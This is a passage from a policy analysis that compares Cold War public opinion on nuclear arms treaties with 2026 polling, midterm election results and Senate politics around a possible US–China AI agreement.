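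Support was much weaker when the question gave cheating as a reason not to sign. In January 1979, Harris asked whether the United States should refuse an agreement because the United States would probably keep its end of the bargain and the Russians would not. About 42% agreed and 50% disagreed. In October, when Harris asked about SALT II itself, 49% agreed and 41% disagreed. Some of those who agreed may tend to agree with any statement, but the contrast with the roughly 70% who favored an agreement in principle is large.

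The prospect of American inferiority also hurt support for SALT II. The Committee on the Present Danger told respondents that by 1985, Soviet missiles would be ten times as able as American ones to destroy protected military targets. After hearing this, 48% were more inclined to oppose the treaty and 18% were more inclined to support it, while 25% said it did not change their position. The question included no opposing argument, so it measures only the effect of the claim when it goes unanswered.

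SALT II's opponents argued that the treaty would speed America's decline. This attack was effective partly because many Americans already thought the Soviet Union was ahead. In a June 1979 CBS/New York Times poll, 43% said the United States was militarily weaker than the Soviet Union, and only 11% said it was stronger. Pew's 2026 survey found a similar pattern on AI and China.

Roper tested arguments about the freeze in April 1983, giving the arguments for and against it to separate parts of the sample.

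| Argument about the freeze | Very convincing | Somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: it would free money for domestic programs | 29% | 35% |
| For: it would reduce tensions and the threat of nuclear war | 23% | 35% |
| Against: the Soviets cannot be trusted to keep to it | 40% | 26% |
| Against: it would leave the Soviets ahead | 30% | 30% |
| Against: neither side would know whether the other was complying | 27% | 26% |

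On average, 29% of respondents found a given argument against the nuclear freeze very convincing, compared with 16% for a given argument in favor. The argument about Soviet cheating was more convincing than the closely related one about verification. People apparently worried more about Soviet character than about the technical means of checking, so better satellites alone would not have reassured them.

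### How verification became part of the argument

SALT II had no inspectors, so each country relied on its own satellites and listening posts. EBSCO's *SALT II Is Signed* notes that neither was allowed to interfere with the other's intelligence gathering about the weapons covered. This arrangement became harder to defend in early 1979, when the United States lost monitoring stations in Iran because of the revolution there. That May, Harris asked Americans about putting replacement equipment in China, which had offered to host it.

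Senator John Glenn considered verification the most important issue. In November 1977 he asked for a simple chart of how well the United States could check each type of weapon. Platt recounts that the chart didn't arrive until June 1978, and that officials still disagreed about some of its numbers. Glenn eventually opposed the treaty, partly because he doubted the government could monitor it.

Both sides of the freeze debate claimed to take verification seriously. A pro-freeze television advertisement, shown in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, promised "strict safeguards against cheating". Opponents said a production freeze could not be checked without inspectors inside Soviet factories, whom Moscow refused to admit. The Texas Observer (1982) answered that American intelligence on those factories was already very detailed. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982),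 a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the public had consistently rejected agreements that relied on Soviet good faith or left America behind.

The polls give only mixed evidence that inspection increased public support. In October 1979, 70% told Harris that the Senate should ratify SALT II if military leaders said the country had adequate means of monitoring a Soviet buildup, far above the 30% in Roper's polls. But in January, 67% had said the Senate should ratify an agreement if military leaders called it a good deal, so the military's approval may have mattered more than the monitoring.

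In the same January survey, 58% agreed that any inspection system would be worthless because the Russians would find a way around it, yet 86% called an agreement vital. At least 44% therefore wanted an agreement while doubting that inspection would work. Some may have thought partial compliance was better than none, and others may have agreed with two statements because each sounded reasonable.

Americans were clearer that both sides had to act. In a May 1982 NBC/AP poll, 50% said the United States should move toward nuclear disarmament only if the Soviet Union did too, 14% supported doing so alone, and 28% opposed it altogether.

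### The INF treaty

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty in December 1987. It abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Two months earlier, half of Americans had agreed that the country should not sign any nuclear agreements because the Soviets would not keep them. The Senate nevertheless approved the treaty 93 to 5 in May 1988.

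The October question measured distrust rather than opinion of this treaty, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They do show that the treaty could win approval even when the public was divided over signing anything with Moscow.

INF had several advantages over SALT II. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile sites and watch the missiles being destroyed. A complete ban is also easier to check than a cap, because finding a single missile proves a violation. The Soviets had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. Under the ratification model discussed earlier, Reagan's anti-communist reputation also made the treaty easier to win support for.

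Gorbachev probably helped too. In July 1988, 44% of Americans said they could trust the Soviet Union more than they could ten years earlier, and only 6% said less. Those with more trust most often gave Gorbachev as the reason, followed by the summits and greater Soviet openness. Only 8% of them mentioned arms agreements. Because so much else had changed since 1979, the INF case can't show how much inspection contributed by itself.

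### How well the comparison fits AI

The best argument for applying the Cold War record to AI is that voters then had stronger reasons to oppose an agreement. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads that could reach American cities, and millions of people might have died if it had broken its word. Most Americans still wanted limits, because the danger came from the weapons as well as from Moscow. Similarly, people who fear that AI could escape human control may see an American system as just as dangerous as a Chinese one. On this view, Americans could distrust Beijing and still support an agreement, as they did with Moscow.

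One argument against using Cold War arms control as a model for AI is that an AI agreement would be harder to verify. Missile silos are visible from space, and SALT II could limit each side to 2,250 launchers because both countries could count them. A data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a dangerous model or running film recommendations, and a finished model can be copied in secret.

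Cheating might also matter more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. By 1979 each superpower could destroy the other many times over, so a few dozen hidden missiles would have changed little. If AI can speed up AI research, a few months of secret training might produce a lead that the other country never closes. A voter who believes this could reasonably oppose a cap on AI even after supporting SALT II.

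AI is also a commercial product, so a limit on it could affect companies' profits and tools that people use every day. Limits on ballistic missiles took nothing away from consumers, because only the armed forces used the missiles. Opponents of an AI limit would therefore have more allies and more arguments than the critics of SALT II had.

Cold War Americans had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, and AI has no equivalent. But Graham found that people knew and cared roughly half as much about arms control as about the weapons, so Cold War voters judged treaties without deep knowledge of them. Voters today may likewise know AI well from using it but know almost nothing about an agreement to limit it.

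These differences matter most for a binding cap, and much less for talks or a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Cold War record is better evidence that distrustful voters can support the idea of a cap than that they would support the terms of an actual agreement. General polls on AI agreements resemble the question on which 71% favored limiting nuclear weapons more than the one on which 30% wanted the Senate to approve SALT II.

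## Elections and official conduct: how far opinion limits engagement

Few senators had reason to fear voters over SALT II, and the November 2026 elections suggest that today's politicians have little to fear over AI talks with China. A binding treaty would be riskier for them, because its opponents would have months to make voters care about it.

### How opinion could restrain officials

Officials who back an agreement could lose votes at the next election, but only if voters hear about it, dislike it and consider it important enough to change their vote.

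Officials may also hold back because they expect attack advertisements. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for the views voters might come to hold once officials have acted and rivals have attacked them for it. A poll showing 55% support for an agreement will do little to reassure a senator who worries about latent opinion. SALT II had twice as many supporters as opponents in late 1978, before most people had heard the case against it.

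Primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidates, are another source of pressure. Only about a fifth of eligible voters vote in midterm primaries, and in safe districts the primary is often the only election an incumbent could lose. Most MAGA Republicans want to limit China's power, and they make up about 61% of Republicans and probably a larger share of the party's primary voters.

MAGA Republicans' larger share of the primary vote makes only a small difference. If they cast 75% of the votes in a primary, and 63% of them and about 40% of other Republicans want to limit China's power, then about 57% of primary voters want to limit it (0.75 × 63% + 0.25 × 40%). The same calculation gives 54% for all Republicans. Republican primary voters are therefore probably divided on China too, though the hawks among them may feel more strongly.

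A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it even if most of the country wants it.

### How much AI and China matter to voters

In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about, and half thought AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. Bores presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

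In other polls, how much AI appears to matter varies widely with the question. The figures below come from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026); Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026); Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026); Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026); and Smeltz and Dong's *Affordability vs. Accountability* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Question | Result | Reported by |
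|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | AI or data centers, under 0.5%; the economy, 22% | Hashim and colleagues |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | AI, 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers, 3% | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI, 1%, the lowest of the options | Mills |
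| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centers affected their vote | A crucial or major factor, 56% | Gage |
| Chicago Council and Ipsos, November 20–22 | How important various tasks are for the new Congress | Regulating AI very important, 46%; reducing the cost of living, 69% | Smeltz and Dong |

The first four questions asked for a main issue, while the last two let people call many issues important. That explains much of the gap between 1% and 56%. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because they expect higher electricity bills. Reason argues that the 3% in NBC's October poll understates the issue, because anger about data centers adds to anger about prices. This is plausible, but people angry about their electricity bills don't necessarily have a view on an agreement with Beijing.

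Foreign policy rarely decides votes either. When the Chicago Council asked in July what mattered most to people's votes, 37% named inflation and the cost of living, 19% government corruption and 19% control of Congress. Only 2% named the war with Iran, as Smeltz and colleagues report. If so few people base their vote on a war their country is fighting, even fewer are likely to base it on a dialogue about AI.

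The Iran war still mattered indirectly, because 86% thought it was bad for the cost of living. AI talks have no such obvious effect on household budgets. A binding slowdown might affect them, since it could lead to fewer new data centers. Its supporters could then campaign on electricity bills as well as safety. Its opponents could answer that it would eliminate jobs in construction and technology.

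Regulating AI, at 46%, came eighth in Smeltz and Dong's ranked list of priorities for the new Congress, behind ending the war in Iran (58%) and improving relations with allies (53%). That is still a large share for an issue that almost nobody based their vote on in 2024. But the figure measures demand for rules at home, and in the Fox News poll many people who wanted such rules preferred that America act independently of other countries.

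### Why a large majority can have little force

A politician can lose votes by supporting a popular agreement. In a hypothetical state with 10,000 voters, 65% favor an AI treaty and 35% oppose it. If a senator votes for the treaty, and that leads 1% of those in favor to switch to the senator and 5% of those opposed to switch to the other candidate, the senator gains 65 votes and loses 175. Although the treaty has almost twice as many supporters as opponents, the senator loses a net 110 votes, and the senator's margin over the other candidate falls by 220 votes, or 2.2 points.

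In general, supporting an agreement gains votes only if

*s* × *a* > *o* × *b*

where *s* and *o* are the shares of voters who support and oppose it, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each group who would change their vote because of it. In the example, more than 2.7% of supporters would have to switch to make up for the losses. Most polls measure only *s* and *o*.

The same reasoning limits how much AI could have affected the midterms. If 0.5% of voters chose their candidate because of AI, and all of them switched from one party to the other, the margin would change by one point. That could decide a very close race but not most others.

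CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives an example of a majority opinion that had little effect on voting. In its exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue might have lost Republicans some votes, but far fewer than the level of opposition suggests.

Small groups of voters can matter if they care enough about an issue. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety network Public First, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate." Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

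An AI treaty could motivate voters on both sides. People who think AI might kill everyone have a strong reason to vote in support of a treaty, and people who think China would use the treaty to overtake the United States have a strong reason to vote against it. No published poll seems to show which group is larger.

### What the 2026 midterms tested

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. According to the law firm, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's threat to jobs, utility bills linked to data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The firm does not list China among these issues, and none of the post-election analyses described here identifies an AI agreement with Beijing as an issue in any race.

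China and AI did appear separately. *Republicans lean into anti-Asian messaging ahead of the midterms* (Samson, 2026) describes Republican campaigns that used unproven claims of Chinese election interference. In Arizona, a video with gong sounds and bamboo-style lettering called the state treasurer, Kimberly Yee, the "Empress of DEI". She blamed her Republican primary opponent, who denied involvement. Anyone who wants to attack an agreement could clearly use hostile images of China, but these campaigns were not about China policy.

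AI was a bigger theme. Hashim and colleagues report that nearly half of the Democratic House campaign committee's messaging for key races mentioned AI or data centers, often to attack Republicans for supporting tax breaks for developers. One Montana ad featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy.

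Foreign policy came up in those ads mostly in connection with prices. PBS News' *Trump wants the midterms to be all about him* (2026) reports that many Democratic ads tied Republicans to Trump's tariffs and the Iran war, which they blamed for higher costs. Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's conclusion that campaign ads were "all about the economy."

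### How the AI groups fared

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $72.3 million on behalf of the AI industry and its critics. According to Gage, industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million and notes that most of the money spent in competitive races went to supporting losing candidates.

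Leading the Future is the main industry network, with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its arguments is that regulation helps China. Gage counts three competitive races that it entered and lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts only one, the South Carolina Senate race, in which Annie Andrews defeated a Republican she called "Data Center Darline".

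Party explains most of the results, so these losses don't show that voters rejected the argument about China. Public First, which gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic, supported candidates of both parties. According to Gage, all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by the industry network, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First.

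Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, but that total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

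Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it had counted by the day after the election were AI "boosters", based on Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress. This figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats.

There is some evidence that running against data centers did not help candidates. Reason notes that Democrats who featured them in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, possibly because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Voters' views were clearer when they could decide the question directly. The side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Mills reports, but candidates' positions on AI seem to have decided few races.

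### What the new Congress may do

Hashim concludes that AI did not decide how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. He expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money. That could happen even if pro-safety spending changed hardly any votes, because politicians act on what they believe about elections.

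The new majority may press for tougher policies on China. WilmerHale expects Democrats to investigate how the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to China, and to question companies that host Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Democrats may also question the federal center that tests AI models, which would probably help with any exchange of testing methods with China. WilmerHale advises companies facing such investigations, so it has a commercial reason to predict many of them, but Democrats have already opened one into the chip sales.

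Congress can also discourage unofficial contacts. In *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026), WilmerHale says that nonprofits' engagement in China concerns both parties and will bring continued oversight. Some nonprofits organize meetings between American and Chinese AI experts, and they might hold fewer if they expect a subpoena. This pressure comes from legislators and may have little to do with what voters want.

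### Do voters follow their leaders?

Many political scientists think voters often take their foreign policy opinions from leaders they trust, whereas the discussion so far assumes that opinion comes first and officials respond. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people form their opinions from the political messages that reach them and tend to accept those from their own side. Early in the Vietnam War, when leaders of both parties supported it, the Americans who followed politics most closely were the most supportive. After the leaders split, well-informed liberals turned against the war, while well-informed conservatives largely did not.

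Adam Berinsky found a similar pattern in *In Time of War* (2009). Americans divided over the Iraq War much as their parties' leaders did. Telling people the correct number of American deaths hardly changed their support for the war, which suggests they weren't judging it by its death toll.

In an experiment published in 2019, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a policy and told others nothing about his position. Republicans were more likely to support the policy if they heard that Trump did, even when the policy was liberal. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics, and most voters know little about AI agreements.

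There is also good evidence that leaders respond to voters. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) described a hypothetical conflict to members of Israel's parliament and randomly varied whether the public supported using force. Members were more willing to use force when the public supported it. But a military strike is far more visible than a dialogue on AI, so leaders have more reason to expect voters to notice it and punish them.

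American opinion on China partly fits the idea that voters follow leaders. Republicans, like Trump, have become more open to cooperation since 2025. But MAGA Republicans, who might be expected to follow him most closely, are less open to it than the rest of the party. They may have started out more hostile and still moved toward his position, and a 2025 figure for the same group would help show whether they did.

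Democrats fit the idea less well, since they still favored cooperation after Trump began courting Xi. They may have followed their own leaders or changed their minds because of prices and events.

### Trump and Xi as a test

Trump's dealings with Xi are the best recent test of whether public hostility to China limits a president. Most MAGA Republicans want to limit China's power, yet Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026. The Washington summit took place less than six weeks before the midterms. Trump could have waited until after the election, so he probably didn't expect his own voters to punish him for it.

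The published polls don't show exactly how this affected his support among MAGA Republicans, because none appears to have tracked their confidence in his China policy before and after the meetings. Pew's latest figures are from March 2026, when 60% of Americans lacked confidence in his handling of China but 71% of Republicans were confident. Axios notes that he had been seeking warmer relations with Xi since a trade truce the previous November, so most Republicans remained confident through at least the beginning of his change of policy.

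Many Republicans seem to trust Trump on China while preferring a harder policy than his. If 71% are confident in him and about 54% want to limit China's power, at least a quarter hold both views. The figures come from different polls taken four months apart, so the estimate is approximate. These Republicans may think he is using friendly meetings to get a better deal, or they may not follow the meetings closely.

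Republicans lost badly in November. The analysts cited here blame prices, corruption and Trump's general unpopularity, and none blames the summits. Trump's opponents criticize him most sharply on China over chips. Hashim and colleagues relay a report that Trump was told Chinese intelligence was targeting the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and chose to do nothing. Such a story combines China with favors to a big company, and would probably make a more effective attack ad than a dialogue on AI safety.

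Trump's experience shows that a Republican president can hold talks and make political promises to Beijing without an obvious revolt by his base. It is weaker evidence about a binding agreement, because he gave up very little on AI, asked Congress for nothing, and tightened some chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The Constitution also bars him from another term, so he has less to fear from voters than most politicians do.

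### Who is most constrained

A majority of Republican primary voters probably want to limit China's power, but there is little sign that they choose candidates on that basis. For now, Republican legislators risk more in a primary by losing Trump's endorsement than by going against those voters' views on China. If Trump negotiated an AI treaty himself, opposing it could be riskier for a Republican senator than supporting it. That pressure could weaken, since Hashim expects the defeat to embolden Republicans to go against Trump.

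Under a Democratic president, party loyalty and the preferences of primary voters would both push Republican senators to vote against an agreement with Beijing. The president's own voters would not be an obstacle, because about two-thirds of Democrats prefer cooperation with China. But a Democrat would be easier to accuse of weakness than a president known as a hawk.

A treaty would be somewhat easier to ratify in the new Senate. If all 55 Democrats voted yes, reaching 67 votes would take 12 Republicans, compared with 20 in the outgoing Senate. If a third of Republicans voted yes, as they did on Obama's New START treaty, an AI treaty would pass with a vote or two to spare. But Obama had to make concessions to get that support, and nuclear arms control was a more familiar subject than AI. On AI, Newsweek found that the two parties' average positions in Congress are close on safety and national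 security, which suggests that Republican votes are at least possible to win.

A Democratic president seeking a binding treaty is therefore the most constrained, mainly by Republican senators. Public opinion would matter mainly through how those senators expect campaign opponents to use the treaty against them. Voters don't seem to constrain either a Democratic president or Republican legislators much on talks, joint statements or an incident channel, unless a crisis with China makes people pay attention.
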